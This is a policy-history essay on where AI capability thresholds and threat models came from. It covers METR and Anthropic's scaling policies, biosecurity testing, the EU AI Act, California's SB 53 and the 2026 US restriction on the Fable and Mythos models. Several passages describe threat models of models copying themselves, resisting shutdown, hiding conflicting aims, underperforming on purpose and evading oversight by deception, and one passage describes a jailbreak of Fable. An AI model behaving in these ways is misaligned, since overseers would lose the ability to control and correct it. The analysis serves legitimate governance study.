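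If early thresholds are often wrong, somebody has to be able to change them. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Several of the changes look like honest corrections, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a false alarm or excusing itself from a commitment, especially when the evidence for the change is confidential. The nuclear industry also revises its own emergency thresholds, but it has to persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, using a public record of minor emergencies. Anthropic needs the approval of its own board, in consultation with the trust that elects most of the board's members.

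## Who supplied the threat models behind AI thresholds

Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's thresholds, but much of the reasoning behind those thresholds came from outside the company. An if-then commitment combines a conditional form, tiered levels, and threat models that explain why a capability is dangerous, and each of these can come from different people. Whether safety researchers made a difference to the anticipatory element of AI rules depends mostly on who supplied the threat models.

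### The form and the levels

In Filan's podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, METR co-founder Beth Barnes dates the work on the form to late 2022. She, Paul Christiano and Hjalmar Wijk were then at the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became METR. They first considered asking each company to write an argument that its model was safe, for someone else to review. Then they considered a common standard that would match particular test results to particular safeguards.

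The companies turned out to be too different for a common standard, which would have needed a long list of exceptions or been much stricter than necessary. Google, for example, already had a team and isolated machines for protecting users' email, while a smaller company would have had to start from nothing. METR therefore encouraged each company to set its own red lines, which helps to explain why today's thresholds are so hard to compare.

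The idea of testing a product before allowing its use was much older. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) compared model evaluation to the tools regulators use to assess food, drugs, airliners and cars.

Anthropic borrowed its levels from biology. American health agencies have published four biosafety levels since 1984, each with stricter laboratory practices than the one below. The lowest covers microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and the highest covers viruses such as Ebola. The agencies could draw on a long record of accidents, since a 1976 survey had counted 3,921 infections caught through laboratory work. Biologists also have a rule that an unfamiliar close relative of a highest-level virus is handled at the highest level until they know more about it.

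Anthropic borrowed its tiered safeguards from biosafety, but it could not use biology to decide which AI models belonged on which level. In its first policy, of September 2023, it acknowledged that the analogy breaks down here, because the top biosafety levels include pathogens that exist today, whereas the upper AI levels were for "systems that have never been built before". Anthropic therefore defined only the level of its current models and the next one up, and promised to define the fourth level before training a model that needed the third. It said its early guesses about higher levels were so speculative that the final version would probably look very different.

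Anthropic also drew on outside sources for its safeguards, basing its security measures on a forthcoming report by Sella Nevo of RAND, Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs and others.

### What the founding documents describe

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* appeared a week after Anthropic's policy and explained the general idea behind such policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google published its first framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

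| Document | Who was behind it | Severe harms described |
|---|---|---|
| *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, May 2023 | 21 authors: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, one at Anthropic, eight at universities and non-profits | Very large harms from people misusing models or from models acting against human wishes |
| Anthropic's first policy, September 2023 | Anthropic, with advice from ARC Evals | Weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves |
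| METR's post, September 2023 | ARC Evals, which credits Christiano with much of the content | Biological weapons, and models that copy themselves |
| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | OpenAI, with no named authors | Weapons, cyberattacks, mass persuasion, and models that act on their own |
| Google's framework, May 2024 | Eight named staff, under senior managers | Misuse of models for biological attacks, cyberattacks, self-copying and AI research |
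| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies and two governments | None in particular |

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how they chose those thresholds and give examples. They could base the thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. The commitments don't specify which harms the thresholds should prevent, so the companies agreed to set thresholds but left the threat models for later. In a separate statement at the same summit, 27 nations did name biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

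Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition, AI development and "self-proliferation", but set no thresholds. Their list is not a set of threat models, because it gives examples of what a model might do without explaining how harm would follow. They included unknown threat models among the limitations of testing.

People were testing for some of these capabilities before anyone published a threshold. Before GPT-4 and Claude were released more widely, ARC Evals checked whether they could copy themselves and gather resources. OpenAI and outside testers examined GPT-4's skill at cyberattacks and buying certain chemicals. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says there was already a lot of interest in such tests when he worked with METR in 2023. He and METR hoped the new policies would make people work harder to "tie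 capabilities to threat models". He claims credit for trying to strengthen that connection, a more modest and plausible claim than having discovered the dangers.

### Weapons

Biologists supplied much of the reasoning about weapons, often at an AI company's request. In a written statement to a US Senate forum in December 2023, Rocco Casagrande of the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific said that Anthropic had approached his firm to test its models. Gryphon had been working with AI developers since February. Project staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity wrote several dozen questions to probe critical knowledge.

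Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, published in July 2023, reports that biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months testing its model. They found that leading models could sometimes produce detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge.

In its September policy, Anthropic planned to work from threat models to capabilities to tests, as in Karnofsky's later example, and to consult leading biosecurity specialists through a written report and workshops. It published and committed to its weapons threshold before the specialists had finished explaining what to watch for, and it acknowledged that disagreements about threat models remained.

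METR also took its weapons example from biologists, citing work by Jonas Sandbrink and Kevin Esvelt. Sandbrink had argued that chatbots might remove some of the barriers that had stopped earlier weapons programmes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for instance, tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Barnes said in 2024 that METR was doing little on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because others had more expertise.

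OpenAI's threat model is harder to attribute. Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist from MIT, was setting up the team responsible for the framework, but OpenAI did not name the people who wrote the weapons section. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative, and it described the severity of an unknown weapon by comparing it with known ones. One example of its highest level was a model that helps an expert create something comparable to a new "CDC Class A biological agent", a reference to the US government's list of the most dangerous known agents.

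Weapons specialists had also begun to think about AI without prompting from AI safety researchers. In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked a small American drug company to speak about how its technology could be misused. The company took a program that normally avoided toxic molecules and changed it to favor them. In less than six hours the program generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The exercise shows that a government laboratory could ask the right question early, although it didn't involve a chatbot or a novice and nobody turned it into a threshold.

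### Replication, automated research and sabotage

ARC Evals supplied most of the early reasoning about "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model gets money and computers, runs copies of itself and adapts to obstacles. Barnes and her colleagues were looking for the easiest way for a model to become very destructive. A model that could take over computers could run thousands of copies of itself, whereas a terrorist group can't hire thousands of capable experts.

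Although Barnes did not think this was the most likely source of catastrophe, METR chose it partly because she expected it to come early and partly because tests would be much less reassuring afterwards. A model with its own resources could put more into improving its abilities than the testers had put into looking for them.

Anthropic's first policy defined this threshold much more precisely than the one for weapons. Anthropic consulted Christiano and ARC Evals and published five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a program that would spread copies of an AI agent across poorly secured test machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

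Suppose a model succeeds at each task one time in ten. Its chance of passing a given task is then:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

It would pass three or more of the five tasks about 77 percent of the time. Anthropic deliberately set the threshold this low because it thought developers could easily improve a model that succeeded one time in ten. But precise scoring did not make the threat model right, and Anthropic later stopped requiring the extra safeguards at this level of ability.

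The fear of automated AI research goes back at least to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". People who worried about losing control of AI developed the idea over the following decades. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI used Good's phrase to describe what might follow once a model could do AI research entirely on its own.

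Google and Anthropic described a different harm from the same capability, which was misuse by malicious people. Google's lower threshold was a model that could, for example, triple the pace of progress in algorithms, which might help such people obtain dangerous AI. Anthropic's early guess at its fourth level referred to a stolen model that would give a "massive boost" to a malicious AI programme. Anthropic gave more attention to the acceleration itself in later versions of its policy.

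Barnes doubts that automated research is a threat model. She calls that description a "type error", because faster research does not itself hurt anyone. She would leave a wider safety margin because of it, since any other danger could then arrive sooner. In her view, the threshold that Anthropic declared met in November 2026 was a warning about how much time there was to prepare for other harms.

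Sabotage by a model entered the frameworks more slowly. Shevlane and colleagues had included deception and a model's awareness that people are testing it among their nine capabilities. Google initially left the risk of AI acting against people to later versions of its framework. Version 2.0, in February 2025, had a section on deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developers'. OpenAI was more hesitant. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the second version of the framework placed replication, deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards in "Research Categories". These categories did not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for full thresholds, and the company was still developing threat models for them.

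| Domain | What had already happened by 2023 | What the threat model added | Main source of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Attempts by people without AI help | Advice from a model lets novices succeed | Biosecurity specialists |
| Cyberattacks | Frequent attacks, some of them severe | Automation replaces scarce skill | Company staff and security specialists, rarely named |
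| Replication | Computer worms that spread by themselves | A model earns money, adapts and resists shutdown | ARC Evals |
| Automated research | Software that made researchers faster | The acceleration feeds on itself | Researchers concerned with loss of control |
| Sabotage | Sabotage by human insiders | A model has conflicting aims and hides them | Researchers concerned with loss of control |

The biologists' claims start from a better record, and researchers can test how much a chatbot helps, which is the main uncertainty. Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* describes a small controlled study in which a 2025 model helped novices somewhat with planning, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

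Claims about loss of control depend on more things happening that have no precedent, and the model may have to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. They are easier to test in one respect, because much of what the model would have to do happens on computers and requires no laboratory or would-be terrorist. Testers still have to use substitute tasks because, as Barnes points out, they can't let a model commit real crimes.

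### Who counts as a safety researcher

In this argument, safety researchers are people who study how advanced AI could cause severe harm. A virologist meets that definition as soon as she starts writing test questions for Anthropic, as does anyone else who helps write a threat model for AI. This makes the conclusion true almost by definition and therefore uninteresting.

A better test is what people worked on before companies started writing thresholds. Christiano and Barnes had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, so they clearly qualify. Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, does not. Madry is a borderline case because he was known for research on making machine-learning systems harder to fool, which matters for safety but has little to do with pandemics or runaway AI.

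By this test, safety researchers deserve most of the credit for the reasoning about replication, automated research and sabotage. They share credit for the reasoning about weapons with biologists, who knew where novices fail. AI companies and safety researchers helped turn that knowledge into a condition on a model's release. The safeguards Anthropic activated in May 2025 therefore owed a great deal to biosecurity specialists, while the reasoning behind its November 2026 finding came from safety researchers.

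The two groups had some ties. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky co-founded, had funded both AI safety research and Esvelt's biosecurity work. Some of the biologists who warned about chatbots were therefore already in contact with people who worried about AI, so the Swiss exercise is better evidence of what weapons specialists would have done on their own.

The conclusion should be narrower: *Safety researchers supplied most of the threat models for loss of control, and helped to turn other specialists' knowledge of weapons into capability thresholds.*

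### Evidence beyond the participants' accounts

Most of this history comes from people who took part in it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says METR introduced the concept in 2023. Barnes and Karnofsky helped develop the policies they describe, and Casagrande's firm worked for AI developers. All of them had some reason to make their own part look important.

The companies' documents provide a partial check, because the companies wrote them before the argument about credit began. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration" in its first policy, OpenAI linked to METR's post, and Google thanked METR for its expertise. These acknowledgements could be generous, since a company may gain from association with a respected outside group. But three competitors credited the same small organisation within eight months, which would be odd if it had contributed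 little.

At least five of the eight people Google listed as developers of its first framework also had some connection with the 2023 paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Lewis Ho and Sebastian Farquhar co-wrote it, and three others are thanked in its acknowledgements.

When AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, they promised to test for "self-replication". By the time of that autumn's AI safety summit in Britain, OpenAI was using ARC Evals' phrase, "autonomous replication and adaptation", for one of the risks it planned to track. The shared phrase is good evidence that OpenAI's staff had read ARC Evals' work, though even without it they might have worried about the same thing under another name.

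Some outside reporting covers the weapons threat model. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes Casagrande bringing a box of test tubes to a briefing for White House officials. The tubes held ingredients that a chatbot had identified and that someone could in principle have assembled into a dangerous virus. The article confirms that a weapons specialist took the threat model directly to the government, but it doesn't show who chose the companies' thresholds.

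These records cannot show what the companies would have written without METR. Barnes allows for "some amount of independent development" at Anthropic, whose staff were already keen on a policy of this kind. She is more confident that the emphasis on red lines, which a company promises not to cross, came mostly from her group.

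## What governments have written, and whether they needed the researchers

Governments began drafting rules for AI before any company had published a capability threshold. Those rules are the best available evidence on premise 4, the claim that regulators alone would have supplied the threat models much later or not at all. We can't observe what regulators would have done without safety researchers, so it helps to decide what would count as evidence before looking at the documents.

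### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence against premise 4 would be an official capability threshold, with its own threat model, written without drawing on the researchers' work. It would also have to be finished before a model with that capability arrived. Wording taken from the researchers is the easiest evidence to find, but it proves only that the drafters had encountered their work, because drafters who could have written their own definition often copy a good one to save time.

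Some invented probabilities show how much these differ in strength. Suppose a reader starts by thinking it 50 percent likely that a regulator needed the researchers.

| What the reader finds | Chance of finding it if the regulator needed them | Chance if it did not | Reader's new estimate that it needed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed wording | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| An independent threshold | 5% | 40% | 11% |

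When a government rule borrows the researchers' wording, that is weak evidence of whether the government needed them, because it would likely have borrowed the wording either way. A threshold that a government developed independently is much stronger evidence, but these have become hard to find, since anyone drafting an AI rule since late 2023 has been able to read the companies' frameworks. The most useful evidence therefore comes from before that date, or from officials who disliked the people promoting the idea.

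### Europe before and after

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The proposal banned a few practices and put strict duties on a list of uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers, marking exams and helping the police. It classed programs as high-risk by their use, regardless of their capability. The Commission could add uses to the list, but it had to consider whether a use had already caused harm or serious concern, as shown by reports or documented allegations. This requirement is close to an observed-condition trigger. The proposal had no category for a model that could help someone build a weapon or that might escape its developer's control.

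General-purpose models entered the text of the EU's AI Act in stages. The member states' negotiators first mentioned them in November 2021, mainly to say that supplying one did not by itself bring a company under the rules. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, was already lobbying for the rules to cover such suppliers. ChatGPT appeared a year later, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of the models behind such products.

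The final Act, adopted in 2024, has a separate tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Its recitals (explanatory notes) mention lower barriers to weapons development, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control and models that copy themselves. Models are first screened by the amount of computation used to train them. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed the computation threshold by the end of 2028.

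A code of practice followed in July 2025, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also define tiers of risk by what a model can do, which are in effect capability thresholds. They must include at least one tier that their models have not reached.

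Outside experts drafted the code for the Commission, and several of them worked on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning who turned to safety research, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who had worked with Koessler on risk thresholds, was a vice-chair of the group on company governance. The Commission's research service also had outsiders study the computation filter and published the result in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025).

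The Commission wrote about uses when it worked mostly alone, and about capabilities once safety researchers were involved. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment in this history, but the models changed as well. GPT-3, the best-known language model in April 2021, was no help to anyone trying to build a weapon, so an official had less reason to think about the possibility. ChatGPT probably explains why legislators turned to general-purpose models, but not why they worried about self-copying, which no customer had complained about. That concern seems to have come from the researchers' list.

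Researchers have also taken wording from governments. METR (2025) published sample language for company safety frameworks, and an older version of that language followed the third draft of the European code. If a company's framework now resembles METR's text, some of its phrasing may have come from that draft.

### Two documents from October 2023

On October 27, 2023, shortly before its AI safety summit, the British government published guidance called *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. One of its nine practices was "responsible capability scaling". Companies were to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The guidance was voluntary and let companies choose their own thresholds.

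Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was five weeks old at the time, and METR's explanation of the general idea was a month old. The similarity in name and structure is probably not a coincidence. Paul Christiano, who had helped devise the idea, was also on the advisory board of the government's AI taskforce.

But so did Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In the same week, the government warned in a published assessment, with input from the intelligence agencies, that generative AI could help violent groups gather knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks. British security officials evidently had the weapons scenario in view, but the mechanism for acting on it was borrowed.

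President Biden signed an executive order on AI three days after the British guidance. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" partly by size and partly by high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction
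- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation"

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop people using the dangerous ability, so the definition concerns what the model could do if misused.

The third example can be traced to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which a group of researchers led by Anderljung published in July 2023. The paper's list of dangerous capabilities includes "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order changes only a few words. A security official could easily have written the first two examples without help, since spies and soldiers have worried about weapons and hacking for decades, but it is much harder to imagine one writing the third.

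In the fifteen months the order was in force, the US government never turned its capability definition into something an official could test. The order's reporting duties depended instead on a computation threshold, which was to apply until the Commerce Department wrote better technical conditions. Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, but it was still based on computation and unfinished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

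### California delegates the threshold

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Computing power and revenue determine which developers have the heaviest duties. Those developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office and publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

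In SB 53, California defined the harms and left each company to define the capability. This avoids writing a bad threshold into law. But California has not had to produce a detailed threat model, so the law is weak evidence that a state could.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of the law led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traces the approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Anderljung, Bengio and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, all reviewed that report in draft. Laws in New York and Illinois have since followed California's. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, as essentially the same framework at the federal level, including its definitions of catastrophic risk. The state laws and the federal bill therefore count as one case of governments reaching this conclusion, rather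 than several separate ones.

Nearly a year into the law's operation, Singer and colleagues were still advising California on basic choices, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also note that some once-hypothetical risks have now been documented, with models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. The state therefore has some observed conditions to work with, at least for cyberattacks.

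The law may have done more to make companies publish their frameworks than to make those frameworks precise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

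It is also getting harder to say who counts as the government. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had moved to the California office that receives the incident reports, another had moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers had moved to OpenAI.

### The restriction on Fable and Mythos

Officials who had spent years attacking the safety community took the most drastic action. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, had spoken of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to capture regulators. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how the administration revived government review of powerful models before release, an idea its own officials had mocked.

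The result was the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models could give the government access up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The scheme was voluntary, and the order ruled out its use as a basis for compulsory licences.

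The threshold was not due until August, but ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reconstructs the events from press reports. Government testers examined Fable before its release and did not tell Anthropic to hold it back. Soon afterwards, researchers at Amazon got the model to reveal flaws in some software. They told Anthropic, and an independent security expert thought the findings were minor. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned them in a previously scheduled call with administration officials. The officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, and when the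 company argued, Trump approved export controls.

The White House was already annoyed that Anthropic had widened access to an earlier Mythos model without telling it. A week after the order, Transformer could not say whether the motive was security, dislike of the company or both.

The government gave little official explanation for the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had heard of a jailbreak that worked on Fable. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Saunders reports in *AIPolitics 21* that Sacks gave a different account, in which a trusted partner found the jailbreak, the government asked Anthropic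 to repair it or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right.

The legal reasons are better documented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on its power to temporarily control emerging technologies, and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Both uses were new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

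Commerce let a group of trusted American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and dropped the restrictions altogether on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reproduces the announcement, in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He did not publish the evaluation. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and deal with security risks proactively, among other things. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick also spoke of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

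The government never published a threshold. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, adds that there was also no technical finding, independent review or way to contest the decision. He is chief technology officer at Mozilla, whose Firefox team had used an early Mythos model to fix 271 bugs, so he had reason to want it back. The government had two of the four parts of a trigger regime, a response and a decision-maker, but it had not said what it was measuring or what value would trigger the response.

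A reported flaw in a safeguard set off the restriction, whereas the June 2 order concerned capability. The government had already tested Fable and presumably knew roughly what it could do, but it had no way to judge how serious a flaw was. Anthropic distinguishes a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous help, from a narrow one, which works only in particular circumstances, and it says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to the narrow kind. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying this, but if it is right, a rule requiring recall after any jailbreak would apply to every model and so be useless as a trigger.

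Anthropic and the White House began working on common benchmarks for jailbreaks, which the rule had lacked, only after the shutdown. The benchmarks were to cover how far the safeguards had failed, which capabilities this exposed and what the practical consequences were.

The public can't use the NSA's threshold to fill the gap. The Next Web reported in August that the White House had finished its framework on time, but that both the tests and the threshold were classified. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the administration had no plans to publish the rest. Some of this secrecy is reasonable. As Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out, a detailed test of attacking skill could help attackers evaluate or improve their own systems. But the secrecy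 also prevents customers and smaller developers from telling whether the government applies the same standard to everyone.

### Three answers

**Regulators would not have produced these threat models.** The Commission's proposal is the best evidence for this answer. The Commission was large and well staffed, set out to regulate AI as a whole and had years to prepare, yet it listed uses that were already causing complaints. In the United States, from January 2025 to June 2026, federal officials had a capability definition to copy, a government testing centre and ample legal powers, but they set no capability threshold for releasing a model. Agencies are organised around harms that already have victims, and no agency had the job of worrying about a model that deceives its overseers.

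The weak point is that officials may reject a rule they are able to write. Trump's advisers discarded the 2023 order because they thought such rules would hold the industry back, and some were also hostile to the people behind it. The researchers' reputation may even have delayed the American threshold, because officials who had dismissed the whole subject as scaremongering needed a reason to return to it.

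**Security agencies would have produced them, as they did with export lists.** Export officials set a limit on quantum computers before any publicly known machine had reached it, and they had started on AI well before the companies did. In 2018 Commerce named AI among the emerging technologies it might control. In January 2020 it began to require licences to export certain software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. Commerce wrote that rule to keep a military advantage and did not need a theory of runaway AI to do so.

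Nuclear weapons are a second example, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret and only the government can test for it properly. In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American arsenal, began working with Anthropic to test the company's models. When the White House finally wanted a cyber threshold, it gave the NSA the job of setting one.

Mayer Brown's lawyers write that Commerce could next place powerful models in a holding category for new technologies, the same one it had used for the satellite software, once it had identified the technical parameters of concern. In June 2026, though, Commerce had the category and the legal power but apparently not the parameters. Biosafety levels had similarly given Anthropic a form without its content. Export licences are also designed for products that a rival wants to acquire, so they would do little about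 a model that sabotaged its own developer at home.

**Governments would have produced them, but only after an incident.** This answer fits the sequence of 2026 well. Officials returned to pre-release review after seeing what a Mythos model could do to software, and they began to discuss the severity of jailbreaks after a jailbreak alarmed them. They already had information about where capabilities were heading. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues that the latest models' abilities are in line with long-term trends. In early 2025, for instance, a team of security researchers predicted that the leading score on a hard software test would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent within roughly a year, and they were largely right. An official who followed the trend could have started then, but it took an alarming event to give officials a reason to act.

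They then moved fast by the standard of most regulation, taking two months to get from the executive order to a finished framework. For ordinary hacking, a delay of some months is tolerable if it produces a better-informed rule.

But the two alarms in 2026 came from one company's account of its own model and another company's test of a safeguard, not from a disaster. Both depended on someone having decided what to look for, which the industry had already done. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that by February 2026 every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had published a framework that named advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Without such tests, the first incident to get a government's attention might have been a successful attack.

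### Whether the researchers gave officials anything to use

In 2026, Joshua Achiam, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, argued that the safety community had failed to give governments decision rules they could use. His criticism applies to all three answers. On this view, it hardly matters who gets the credit, because the researchers supplied worries and tests but not the rules an official needs when a decision has to be made quickly.

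Achiam also feared where improvised rules might lead. He warned at the time that the dispute over Fable might make it normal for people to prove their citizenship before using software. Transformer quoted him on states' wish to control the internet: "The urge to build digital firewalls exists and hasn’t manifested fully."

The main criticism has plenty of support. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), published more than a year after the Seoul commitments, concluded that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies keep discretion at the main decision points. Such a framework sets out what the company's own staff should consider, but it gives an outside official no number to check, no deadline and no power to act.

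A usable rule for the Fable case might have given the developer 48 hours to fix a jailbreak or withdraw the model if outside testers could use the jailbreak to make the model complete at least five of ten simulated attacks, and no other public model could complete more than two. These numbers are invented, and experts would argue about all of them, but an official could have applied the rule in June. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, Fable would have stayed online under this rule.

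Even that rule would need careful testing. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of a multi-step attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview in three. With so few attempts, a difference of one success could easily be due to chance.

Defenders of the researchers can reply that researchers did offer rules and governments rejected them. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, had a safety group among its sponsors. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that the bill targeted models with a "hazardous capability" and used a training computation threshold to avoid burdening the rest. Newsom vetoed it, partly because he doubted that cost and computation were the right test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended such thresholds as the best available way to reduce the burden of regulation, since they exempt most developers. Just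 Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the Trump administration also discarded the 2023 executive order's scheme for collecting developers' test results, which was meant to reveal the kind of risk that later alarmed the administration.

The reply is partly fair. Governments did reject rules that would have given them earlier warning, and the researchers can't be blamed for a veto. But Lutnick could not have used a computation threshold to judge whether Amazon's discovery was serious. Achiam seems mostly right about the rule that was missing in June 2026, though the government's own testers and the companies had not written it either.

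### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

Whether governments needed the researchers depends on the harm. The table shows which harms each document singles out. It omits the British guidance, which left companies to set the thresholds.

| Document | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Lower barriers for non-experts | Automatic discovery and use of software flaws | Evading human control by deception |
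| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Cyber offence | Loss of control |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Expert-level help | Attack without meaningful human oversight | Evading the developer's or user's control |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Not covered | Classified threshold | Not covered |

Safety researchers' influence is easiest to see in the three documents that cover everything. The document in the bottom row came from an administration that wanted little to do with those researchers, and it sets a threshold only for cyberattack.

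The researchers' contribution looks smallest for cyberattack. Governments already employ large numbers of people who attack and defend computers, attacks happen every day, and the NSA got its threshold within months of the administration becoming alarmed. That threshold still came late, after a model with worrying abilities had arrived and the companies had set their own thresholds. Premise 4 holds under the strict reading of "much later", but the delay was a matter of months.

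Whether governments needed the researchers is hardest to judge for weapons. The Swiss laboratory that asked about misuse of drug-discovery software in 2021, the British assessment and the American nuclear tests suggest that weapons specialists in government would have thought of AI themselves. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 called for testing models for weapons and cyber risks, but his administration left weapons out when it chose a threshold. Without safety researchers, governments would most likely have had secret assessments and some testing, with no public condition on release until something frightened them, possibly an attack with thousands of victims.

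In none of the five cases is there any sign that officials came up with the idea of loss of control independently. The wording in the 2023 order matches the researchers' own, and the idea is missing from both documents that officials wrote without close contact with them. An incident might not have led officials to the idea either, because a model that successfully hid its aims would produce no incident to investigate, and a minor case could be mistaken for an ordinary software fault.

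Premise 4 is therefore better stated harm by harm: *Without safety researchers, governments would probably have written thresholds for cyberattack within months of the capability appearing and for weapons only after a scare, and would probably still have none for loss of control.*

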